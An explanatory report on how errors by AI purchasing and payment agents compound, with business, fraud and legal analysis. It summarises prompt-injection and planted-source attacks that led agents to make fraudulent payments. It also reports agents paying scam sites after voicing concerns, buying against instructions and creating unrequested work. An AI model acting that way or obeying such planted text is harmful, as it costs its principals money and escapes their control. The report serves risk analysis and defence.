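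Lengthening a task can also make a model less accurate on its first steps. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao gave each model a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps. In every experiment, average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The problems were artificial, but the results suggest that a firm could lower p as well as n by giving its agent one supplier's correspondence at a time instead of the whole inbox.

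People are giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a nearly tenfold rise, in the first half of 2026, in the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. This figure does not measure how often Codex completed such tasks correctly.

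### How much self-correction helps

The risk can be far lower than the simple formula gives if an agent corrects its own errors. If it repairs a share c of them before acting on them, the effective chance of error per step is p × (1 − c). When p is 1% and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, the chance of at least one uncorrected error in 100 steps falls from 63% to about 10%.

Agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. METR's researchers read the records of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much more likely to change its approach after an action failed instead of repeating it. But agents still struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information.

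Programming gives agents unusually clear feedback. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes long coding runs as a loop in which the agent plans, writes code, validates it and repairs what is wrong. An agent gets an error message when its code fails a test, but the distributor's agent gets the usual confirmation from the purchasing system even when it orders 500 skillets that nobody wanted. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents usually had evidence of the error and didn't act on it. Success rates from coding are therefore likely to overstate how well an agent would catch its own mistakes when handling email.

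### The cost of repetition

An agent doesn't have to make a second mistake to do more damage. It can repeat the first one. The loss is then:

loss = actions per hour × cost per action × detection delay in hours

The detection delay is the time until someone able to stop the agent notices the error. In the case of the abandoned stock sheet, the distributor's agent orders a $400 box of thermometers every 30 minutes. Suppose this starts when the office closes at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody notices until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. By then the agent has placed 128 orders, for 6,400 thermometers at a total cost of $51,200.

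The loss grows in proportion to each of the three factors. A larger box at $800 would double the loss, and so would a check every 15 minutes. If somebody looked at the orders at 09:00 on Saturday, the delay would be 16 hours and the loss $12,800.

The ledger-repair agent in Mandiant's report made thousands of cheap requests and ran up a bill of almost the same size in under an hour. A person who checked every morning would have prevented most of the thermometer orders but none of the ledger bill. Only an automatic limit works quickly enough to contain the cost of fast, cheap actions.

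A spending cap limits the loss no matter how often the agent acts. Suppose the distributor caps thermometer orders at $2,000 per calendar day, and the agent has spent nothing on Friday by 17:00. It can place five orders on Friday evening, five on Saturday, five on Sunday and five after midnight on Monday, for a total of $8,000 instead of $51,200. If the cap applied to any 24-hour period, the total would be $6,000, because the limit wouldn't reset at midnight. Under either cap, each further day of delay costs $2,000, compared with $19,200 without one.

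These figures are for money spent, and the firm may get some of it back by returning the thermometers or selling them over time. They also exclude anything the agent orders after someone notices the problem but before they can stop it.

In June 2026, some Codex users found that their usage allowance drained while they did nothing, or that a single message used it up. OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of faults, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Automatic code reviews ran too often, the agent split tasks into unnecessary subtasks, and failed jobs kept retrying in the background. Part of the apparent usage was a counting error. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and restored users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

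### Fan-out

Each request in Codex produced several subtasks, which added to the total. Errors can multiply in the same way when several agents read the same material. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agents running side by side can pass on errors only if they share messages, files or notes, as they would in many office set-ups.

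Let R be the fan-out, the average number of further errors that each error causes. One error causes R errors in the next round, each of those causes R more, and the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Suppose the distributor adds agents for the warehouse, the accounts and the sales desk, and all three read the purchasing agent's notes. Suppose also that each agent that accepts an error passes it on to three more readers or tasks. If each accepts a wrong note half the time, R is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5. If the firm makes them check the original email first, and they then accept only one wrong note in five, R falls to 3 × 0.2, or 0.6.

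| Round | New errors, R = 0.6 | Total, R = 0.6 | New errors, R = 1.5 | Total, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 20.8 |

With R at 0.6, the total levels off at 2.5 errors, however long the process runs. In general, when R is below 1, the total approaches 1 / (1 − R). With R at 1.5, the total grows without limit and reaches about 21 by the fifth round. The check on the original email can prevent this growth even if it misses some errors, as long as it brings R below 1.

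These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Even when R is 1.5, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the first three readers accepts the note, and about a 24% chance that the error eventually dies out by itself. Growth must also slow once most of the agents that could pick up the error have it. In a firm with four agents, at most four can be misinformed, though they can still produce 21 wrong orders, notes and replies.

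### Two agents that keep replying

When two agents each answer every message from the other, each message triggers one reply, so R is 1. The number of messages per round stays constant, and the exchange continues until something interrupts it. When three agents in a group chat each answer every message from the other two, each message triggers two replies, so R is 2. Starting from one message, the tenth round of replies would contain 1,024 messages.

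Shapira and colleagues deliberately produced the two-agent version by having Ash and Flux relay messages for about an hour. Besides relaying messages, the agents began designing a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as reusable instructions, so the loop created work that nobody had requested. The agents then ended the loop themselves, which no one would have expected from the formula alone.

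The researchers got the idea from a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut down Flux. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them continue. A busy exchange between agents can look like a runaway loop when a person is keeping it going, and someone who has to decide quickly whether to shut it down may not be able to tell the difference.

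In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, because the chat labelled them with its account number. It began posting its source code in public to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux realised its mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation. Ash's diagnosis didn't reduce the fan-out, because R depends on what agents do with an error.

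### An outdated notice in a team of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single false statement spreads. They built teams of three or four agents, with roles such as product manager, engineer and reviewer, on six popular frameworks (software kits for making agents work together). The researchers planted one plausible but outdated notice, about data moving to a new source, in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, leaving out any that rejected it.

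In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

How fast the error spread depended on how the team was arranged. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. If a coordinator handed out the work, it spread to everyone as soon as the coordinator accepted it. When all the agents shared one conversation, it reached them all within three messages.

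Where an error started mattered even more in teams with a coordinator. On LangGraph, an error planted in the coordinator spread to the whole team, but one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of the team on average. On CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. If the distributor has one agent that assigns work to the rest, it should check that agent's notes most carefully.

Xie and colleagues explain the spread with a formula similar to the one for fan-out. In each round, β is the chance that a message containing the error convinces an agent that reads it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error again. A third number, ρ, describes how densely the agents are connected. When five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. An error tends to grow in the early rounds if:

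β × ρ > δ

The researchers let a meaningless codeword spread through such a group of five and estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. The left side is then 1.48, about 60 times the right side. They warn against reading much into the exact ratio when δ is so close to zero, and they describe the formula as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor. It still helps explain the result, because the agents passed the codeword on fairly often and almost never dropped it.

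The formula fails for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the formula gives no growth, yet the notice reached nearly every agent in the chains. Each agent in a simple chain has one new reader, so R can't exceed 1. The error doesn't multiply, but it can still reach the agent that places the order.

The planted notice was easier to believe because it sat in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. In a second experiment, the researchers sent a false claim as an ordinary message instead. On its own, the claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting, though in one setting the rate was 46.7%. When the researchers added a phrase such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to between 85% and 100% on five of the frameworks. On the sixth, CrewAI, it was between 32%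 and 52%.

Having each agent review its own message before sending it kept the final result free of the false claim in only 1% to 19% of runs when the claim came with a show of authority or an invented security emergency. A separate layer of software that split messages into individual claims, checked them and sent back those that contradicted confirmed facts kept 89% to 94% of results clean on average, depending on its strictness. It needed roughly two to five times as much text processing per safe result as self-review did. When the layer could find false claims but not block them, only 3% of results stayed clean, hardly better than with no protection.

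Xie and colleagues also argue that errors are harder to correct later. Interventions at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and interventions at the sixth step came after 3.9. But mistaken work accumulates almost by definition when nobody intervenes, and the experiment didn't measure how much effort the corrections took.

### Chains that reduced errors

Passing text from agent to agent had the opposite effect in another experiment. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an improved answer. The researchers broke the 1,250 answers into claims and scored them for hallucination, meaning plausible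 statements without factual support, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
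| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim amplified | 7.3% |
| True claim wrongly changed or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The three-agent chain lowered its hallucination score partly by removing doubtful sentences, which also removed whatever was true in them. A single model given reference documents hallucinated more than the chain but was more accurate, scoring 0.815.

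The falling scores could also partly reflect differences between the models, not just the benefit of passing text along. In the main experiment, the average scores and the number of answers from each model imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and DeepSeek-V3 second, with Llama 3 70B third in the longer chains. A further test with the models in different orders suggests that model differences explain only part of the improvement. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, worse than those ending with Llama but still better than the 0.418 of a single agent.

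### Why the results differ

Models can check a claim about photosynthesis against what they learned in training, but they can't check a notice that a particular team's data has moved, because whether the notice is true depends on private facts. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains were therefore much better placed to spot a false statement than those in Xie and colleagues' teams.

The agents also had different jobs. Each agent in the chains was asked to improve the text, which included fixing errors. The teams were doing other work, such as writing code or analysing data, and the notice was background to it. An engineer who stopped to question where the data came from would have been neglecting the assignment. The notice also carried authority, unlike a hallucination in an earlier answer. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a lot, since claims without authority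 mostly died out in their teams too.

The two studies also measured different things. Xie and colleagues followed one false statement to see whether it persisted. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over many claims, and an average can improve while a particular error persists. In their chains, the next agent kept or amplified a false claim in 28.6% of the cases they tracked. If one of those claims were a bank account number, it could still cause harm even if the rest of the text became more accurate. They didn't test hostile messages, which they list as a limitation.

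Most messages between the distributor's agents are more like the outdated notice than the questions about photosynthesis, because no model learned in training whether the owner approved 500 skillets or which spreadsheet the warehouse still updates. If the purchasing agent writes "500 skillets at $14, confirmed", the accounts agent can't check this against general knowledge, and "confirmed" gives the note the kind of authority that helped false claims spread in Xie and colleagues' teams. In the chains, later agents could always see the original question. The distributor could likewise give its accounts agent the supplier's email along with the note, though neither study tested this remedy on business records.

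## Fraudulent and mistaken payments

An agent's mistake usually becomes expensive when a payment goes out. At the restaurant-supply distributor, each payment relies on records that people and agents made earlier, and a forged or misread message can make any of them wrong.

### From supplier record to settlement

The supplier record holds each supplier's name, phone number and bank account. The distributor creates it once and uses it for every later invoice. When an invoice arrives, the agent compares it with the order and the warehouse's record of the delivery. If the details match and the amount is under $10,000, the agent approves the invoice and instructs the bank to pay. The distributor's bank and the recipient's bank then complete the transfer, a step called settlement.

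| Step | How an error can enter | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | A forged email changes the bank account | Correct the record |
| Order | The agent mistakes a question for an order | Cancel before the supplier ships |
| Matching | The agent checks the invoice against an order it wrote by mistake | Reject the invoice |
| Approval | A forged message claims that the owner has approved | Withdraw the approval |
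| Transfer | A retry sends the same payment twice | Ask the bank to stop the payment |
| Settlement | An earlier error takes effect | Ask the recipient's bank to freeze and return the money |

Until the agent instructs the bank, the distributor can fix most mistakes itself. After the payment settles, recovering the money depends on the recipient's bank and often on the recipient. A supplier that was paid twice will usually return the money or deduct it from the next bill, but a thief will move it to another account, sometimes within hours. An instant payment settles in seconds, while a batch payment may leave a few hours to cancel it.

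### A changed bank account

Suppose the distributor buys cookware from one supplier every week and pays $9,000 each time. The agent receives a forged email in the supplier's name saying that the supplier has changed banks, and it updates the supplier record. It pays the next invoice on day 0 and four more on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. The supplier gives its customers 30 days to pay, so it has no reason to complain until day 30, when it phones to ask for its money.

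By then $45,000 has gone to the thief, and the distributor normally still owes the supplier that amount for the cookware. After the agent changed the record, the payments looked normal because the invoices were genuine, the goods had arrived, and every amount was under $10,000. The thief had to deceive the agent only once, because the agent took the account number from the record each week.

The formula for repeated actions (frequency times cost times detection delay) gives about $38,600 for a delay of 30 days. The actual loss is higher because the first payment goes out at the start of the delay. If the distributor had found out on day 10, it would have lost two payments, or $18,000. Finding out on day 1 would still have meant losing $9,000 unless a bank could stop the transfer. Only a check before the first payment could reliably have prevented the whole loss.

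### What email fraud costs

Criminals were using business email compromise to steal from firms long before AI agents handled invoices. The thief breaks into or imitates an email account that the victim trusts, then asks for a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Losses were 10% higher than in 2024, and only investment fraud cost victims more.

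These figures include other frauds besides changed supplier accounts. One victim was an elderly house buyer in Missouri who received false instructions, supposedly from a title company, to wire more than $1.3 million. The figures leave out victims who never complained and forged emails that clerks ignored, so they measure the damage but not how often a clerk makes the mistake.

In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in stolen money across 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58%. The cases cover several types of fraud, and victims don't necessarily get all the frozen money back. Some recoveries depended on luck. A city government in Oregon recovered a wire of more than $6 million because the team already knew of the receiving account from another fraud a month earlier.

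The FBI advises victims to immediately ask their bank to recall the payment, then file a complaint with the full transaction details. On day 30, the distributor's latest payment is two days old and the other four are nine to 30 days old, so the thief has probably already moved the money from those four out of the account. If the bank could freeze 58% of the latest payment, the distributor might recover about $5,200 of its $45,000.

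### Would an agent do better than a clerk?

An agent can compare every digit of every account number with the previous invoice, and it doesn't rush at the end of the week as a clerk might. But a clerk may know the supplier's bookkeeper and find it odd that she didn't mention a new bank. The clerk can then phone to check, while an agent can call only if the firm has given it the means. There is no good direct comparison of agents and clerks, so the case for either rests on tests of agents alone.

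In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to complete ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents ran on six current models, several of them cheaper versions. Depending on the model, they took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites. They took that step in 28% of payment scams but in only 2% of scams aimed at getting passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

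When the researchers asked the same agents directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where agents went ahead, they had first mentioned a specific risk on the site. One agent questioned a $150 deposit payable to a private owner, then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern usually justified going ahead by citing the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The distributor's agent could make the same mistake with its $10,000 limit, since small invoices that don't need the owner's approval could still be fake.

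In a test with three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams reduced the share of harmful actions by 24 percentage points and the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues made the signs of fraud visible before the final step, so the agents may have had an easier task than a clerk reading a well-written email.

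Agents can also keep paying a dishonest supplier. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents ran simulated online stores for a year, and about a quarter of the available suppliers were fraudulent. All 18 models paid some of them. The fraudulent suppliers' share of spending ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus, though it varied a lot between runs. Most of this money went on repeat orders. Agents had to infer from their losses which supplier had sent a defective batch. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of any model even though 18.48% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers, so a firm that looked only at profits could easily miss the problem.

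Comparing documents can mislead an agent if an attacker has planted several of them. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent refused cruder requests but accepted a false bank routing number once it appeared in five planted sources, including meeting notes and a reminder from a trusted sender. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a similar attack on an agent that looks for fraudulent invoices, in which a planted note attributes mismatched account numbers to a change of bank. A clerk might fall for either trick, but the agent is probably more vulnerable if it has no source outside the firm's files.

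Agents are probably better than clerks at spotting a changed digit but worse at acting on it. If so, a firm would gain most by having the agent compare the documents and the harness block payment to any new account until a person has checked the account.

### Attempts, demonstrations and losses

In July 2026 a public database recorded an incident in which criminals apparently stole money through AI agents. The entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, describes two campaigns "resulting in financial losses and security risks" for users and classes the harm as having already happened. But an AI system generated this description, and the original research, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, documents real attempts without identifying any user whose agent made a payment.

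In one campaign, a website posed as the documentation for programming software. Text hidden from human visitors told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, either by card or with a small amount of cryptocurrency. Zscaler, a security company, tested the site on agents running on 26 models, and agents on four models paid. The test used no real money, and the agents had no spending limits. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but they were for larger amounts and may have come from other frauds.

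The second campaign tried to make agents trust an imitation of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site, each under different conditions, but none did when the researchers also supplied the official site. This is a good reason for a purchasing agent to compare a new payee with a record the firm already trusts.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October Axios article, that major American banks had detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Customers had usually given the agents their passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. Unnamed sources also said that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. However, many banks can't tell whether a user requested an agent's action, so the user may have requested some of the actions that appeared independent.

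According to Mills, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied that the bank had observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." Both can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution, and an agent that a customer has let in isn't necessarily rogue. Most banks let agents view accounts without moving money, or plan to. A follow-up by CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, also describes customers handing over their passwords. Neither article identifies a customer who lost money.

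The clearest confirmed loss caused by an agent is the $50,000 cloud bill that Mandiant reported, which did not involve theft. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine also lost money, but to people invited to test it. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, but its report discusses these under criminals' use of AI, so they are not a count of deceived agents. Thefts through agents may well have happened without anyone publicly reporting them, but attempts and laboratory tests are much better documented than losses.

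### Controls on payments

Most of the controls that protect clerks also work for agents, but each catches only some errors. The table applies them to the changed bank account, the order for 500 unwanted skillets, and an invoice that the agent pays twice.

| Control | Changed bank account | Unwanted skillets | Invoice paid twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoice, order and delivery | No | Only if someone else wrote the order | Yes, if it marks orders as paid |
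| Call the supplier on a known number | Yes | Only if the call covers the order | No |
| Check the payee's name | Often | No | No |
| Require two approvers | If one checks the new account | If one asks who placed the order | If one sees the earlier payment |
| Limit payments | Reduces the loss | If the limit is below $7,000 | If the limit covers the total |

Accountants call the first control three-way matching. It stops invoices for goods that nobody ordered, that never arrived, or that were billed at the wrong price. It failed in the skillet case because the agent had written the order itself. A firm can avoid this by having a person confirm unusually large orders before the agent uses them for matching.

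Srivastava and Paul (2026) show in *Agentic Commerce Bench* why an agreed price matters. They work for Gordon AI and tested their own detectors on simulated payments by agents buying online services. The detectors flagged 410 of 411 accidental double payments, but only 3% of overcharges by genuine sellers. Honest prices in the simulation varied so much that catching more overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The distributor's orders state a price, so comparing each charge with that price would catch most overcharging there.

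A phone call would have prevented the whole $45,000 loss if an employee had called the supplier, on the number already in the record, before anyone changed its bank account. Checking every such change this way would take 40 calls a year if the distributor had 200 suppliers and each changed banks once every five years. The harness should also protect the phone numbers, because a thief who can change a supplier's number before requesting a new bank account will receive the call. *A2AS* (2025), which proposes security controls for agents, likewise suggests that a person confirm bank account details in invoices.

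With a payee name check, the bank compares the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. American banks don't have to offer one for all transfers. A thief can get around the check by opening an account in a similar name or by claiming that the supplier uses a payment company. The harness should also stop the payment if the names don't match, since the agents in Wu and colleagues' tests still made 22% of the payments to private individuals.

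Requiring two approvers for a payment helps if they check different evidence. If both rely on the forged email, or on a supplier record that already contains the false bank account, the second approval adds little. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same files are a particularly weak check.

The distributor's $10,000 limit did not stop five payments of $9,000. A limit on payments to new accounts would work better. For example, the harness could allow one payment to a changed account and hold the next until the supplier confirms by phone that the money arrived. That would reduce the loss from $45,000 to $9,000, or to $1 if the first payment were only $1.

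Human checks are hardly worth their cost for very small payments. Srivastava and Paul measured a median payment of $0.007 among agents buying online services and put the cost of one human review at 143 times that, or about $1. The same review would cost about 0.01% of a $9,000 invoice.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to record that a user has permitted an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, records this permission in digitally signed mandates.

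Suppose the owner wants ten cases of pans and is at the computer when the agent finds them. The seller signs a final checkout that lists the goods and the price. A trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows the checkout to the owner for approval. Approving it produces a Checkout Mandate for the seller and a Payment Mandate for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the seller's signed checkout. If somebody changed the order from ten cases to 100, the code would no longer match and the seller would have to reject it.

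An owner who won't be present for a purchase can approve limits in advance, such as a product and a maximum price. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The seller and the payment companies use ordinary software to check that the purchase is within the owner's limits, and they return signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party saw. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving the dispute to others.

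A valid mandate proves that the owner or the agent signed a particular purchase, but not that the purchase was a good idea. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this point about the protocol's earlier version, which secured the transaction but not the reasoning that led to it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. An attacker can use a false product listing or message to get the agent to put the wrong purchase in a genuine mandate, without forging a signature. They listed 48 threats, rated eight as high-risk, and demonstrated all eight on a test system they had built because they found no complete public deployment.

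According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), the AP2 specification does not enforce limits on who may receive the money. A user might then approve an amount and a product without effective control over the payee, which is what the thief changed in the distributor's case. AP2 is also built around a checkout, which the distributor's weekly bank transfers don't have. Even a signed limit naming the supplier's account would not help if the owner believed the forged email and signed a new limit naming the thief's account.

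An accurate record can also leave out the instruction that matters. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced in July, would generally require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking those records to the shop's and the payment service's.

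### Who bears the loss

How the law treats a payment depends heavily on whether the customer authorised it. If a thief breaks into the distributor's bank account and makes a payment, that payment is unauthorised. In the changed-account case, however, the distributor's own agent instructed the bank, using access the firm had given it, so the bank would probably treat those five payments as authorised even though a thief caused them.

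In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business transfers, and under it the distributor would normally bear the $45,000 loss unless it could recover the money from the thief. The recipient's bank may generally rely on the account number alone, provided it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people. A firm can bear the loss even when a thief sends the payment, if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. American courts have sometimes assigned a loss to whichever of the buyer and the supplier could more easily have prevented it, which could help the distributor if the forged email came from the supplier's own hacked mailbox.

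American consumers have more protection. Regulation E caps their liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, and the cap is $50 if they promptly report a lost or stolen card or password. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or password to the person who made it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule wasn't written for AI agents. If an agent counts as such a person, or as the consumer's tool, the bank has a good argument for refusing a refund. If hidden instructions on a website made the agent pay, the consumer could argue that the thief who planted them initiated the transfer.

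The United Kingdom gives small victims the most protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse people whom a fraudster deceived into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. A British distributor of that size could recover nearly all of a loss equivalent to $45,000, but a larger one would have no right to reimbursement under the rule. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the fraudster deceived only the customer's software. A bank could also try to refuse a claim by arguing that the customer was grossly negligent in letting an agent change account numbers unchecked, although the standard for gross negligence is high.

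European Union law requires banks to refund most unauthorised payments, but generally not payments that a customer authorised because of an email forged in a supplier's name. If a payment goes to the account number the customer supplied, the bank has normally carried it out correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. A euro-area bank that fails to perform a required payee name check may have to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result, but a customer who ignores a warning from the check bears the risk. Businesses that submit payments in batches, as an agent paying many invoices may well do, can opt out of the check, but they then give up both the warning and the possible refund.

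*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for purchases by AI "murky". Much of the uncertainty arises when an agent logs in with its user's password. British and EU law lets licensed companies start payments with a customer's consent, and sets out who is responsible if something goes wrong. An agent using its user's password has no such licence, and the bank may not know that an agent is involved.

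## Unauthorised negotiation and contracts

An agent can cost its firm money just by agreeing to something in an email. The restaurant-supply distributor's agent told a supplier that an order for 500 skillets was confirmed, when the supplier had only asked whether the firm might want them. The firm had not paid anything at that point, but whether it already owed the supplier anything depends on contract law.

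### From enquiry to contract

A contract forms when one side accepts the other's offer, which is a proposal definite enough that acceptance completes the deal. In the United States, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed written record that states the quantity, but an email with the sender's name at the bottom usually meets this requirement.

| Stage | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
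| Enquiry | "Are you interested in skillets?" | Commits nobody |
| Offer | "We will sell you 500 at $14 each" | Allows the buyer to complete the deal by accepting |
| Counter-offer | "We'll take them at $12" | Rejects the offer and makes a new one |
| Acceptance | "Agreed, please send them" | Commits both sides |
| Performance | The supplier ships and the buyer pays | Carries out the contract, and can itself count as acceptance |

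The supplier's actual question, "Would you take 500 of the 10-inch skillets if we held the price at $14?", falls somewhere between an enquiry and an offer. If a court read it as an offer, the agent's reply of "confirmed" formed the contract at once. If it was only an enquiry, there was nothing to accept, and the agent's reply was at most the distributor's offer to buy. The purchasing manager could then have withdrawn that offer with one email, at no cost, until the supplier accepted it by promising to deliver or by shipping the skillets.

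Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have understood, rather than what the sender privately intended. This makes contract law easier to apply to software. The supplier saw only an email from the distributor's usual purchasing address, so a court does not have to decide whether a language model can intend to buy skillets.

### Actual and apparent authority

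In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The purchasing manager is the distributor's agent in this sense. She has actual authority to do what the distributor has told her she may do and anything that reasonably implies.

She can also bind the firm through apparent authority, which depends on what the firm's conduct, rather than her own claims, leads outsiders to believe. Suppose the owner privately tells her not to buy more than 100 units of anything, but she orders 500 from a supplier that has taken her orders for years and doesn't know about the limit. Once the supplier ships them, the firm normally has to honour the order, because it gave her a job that usually comes with the power to place such orders.

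Software is not a legal agent in most legal systems because it can't consent to the role, own property or answer a lawsuit. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that American courts cannot impose damages on a program, so they have to hold a user, developer, operator or other legally recognised party responsible. Contract law mostly treats an AI agent as a tool, and an email it sends as an email from the firm that uses it.

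A firm may have less protection against unauthorised orders from its software than from its staff. If a warehouse worker with no role in purchasing ordered 500 skillets, the firm could argue that the supplier had no reason to think he was allowed to. If the software is treated as the firm's tool, the firm can't make that argument, because there is no second person who could have exceeded their authority. Some lawyers would instead apply the rules of agency to AI by analogy, which would let a firm disown a deal if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the software had exceeded its limits. The two approaches usually lead to the same result, since a supplier rarely knows what those limits are.

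An agent's technical permissions do not reliably show what it is authorised to do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that share computer systems, points out that platforms grant permissions by role and seldom change them, while people reassign tasks from hour to hour. The distributor's agent always has permission to email the skillet supplier, but its authority to buy skillets depends on what the manager has decided that week.

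### Rules for contracts made by software

American law has dealt with contracts made by software since long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. The act applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from a history of emailed orders.

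Section 14 of the act lets programs make contracts with each other or with people. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The distributor therefore can't get out of the skillet order merely because nobody at the firm read the email. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also applies in New York.

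Section 10 lets a person undo a mistake they made while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 in an online shop that shows no confirmation screen. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The distributor can't use this rule because its software made the mistake, not a person.

Another part of section 10 might help a firm that agrees on checks in advance. Suppose the distributor and the supplier agree that the supplier will call the manager about any order over 100 units. If the supplier skips the call and the distributor has followed the procedure, the distributor can avoid an erroneous order that the call would have caught. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

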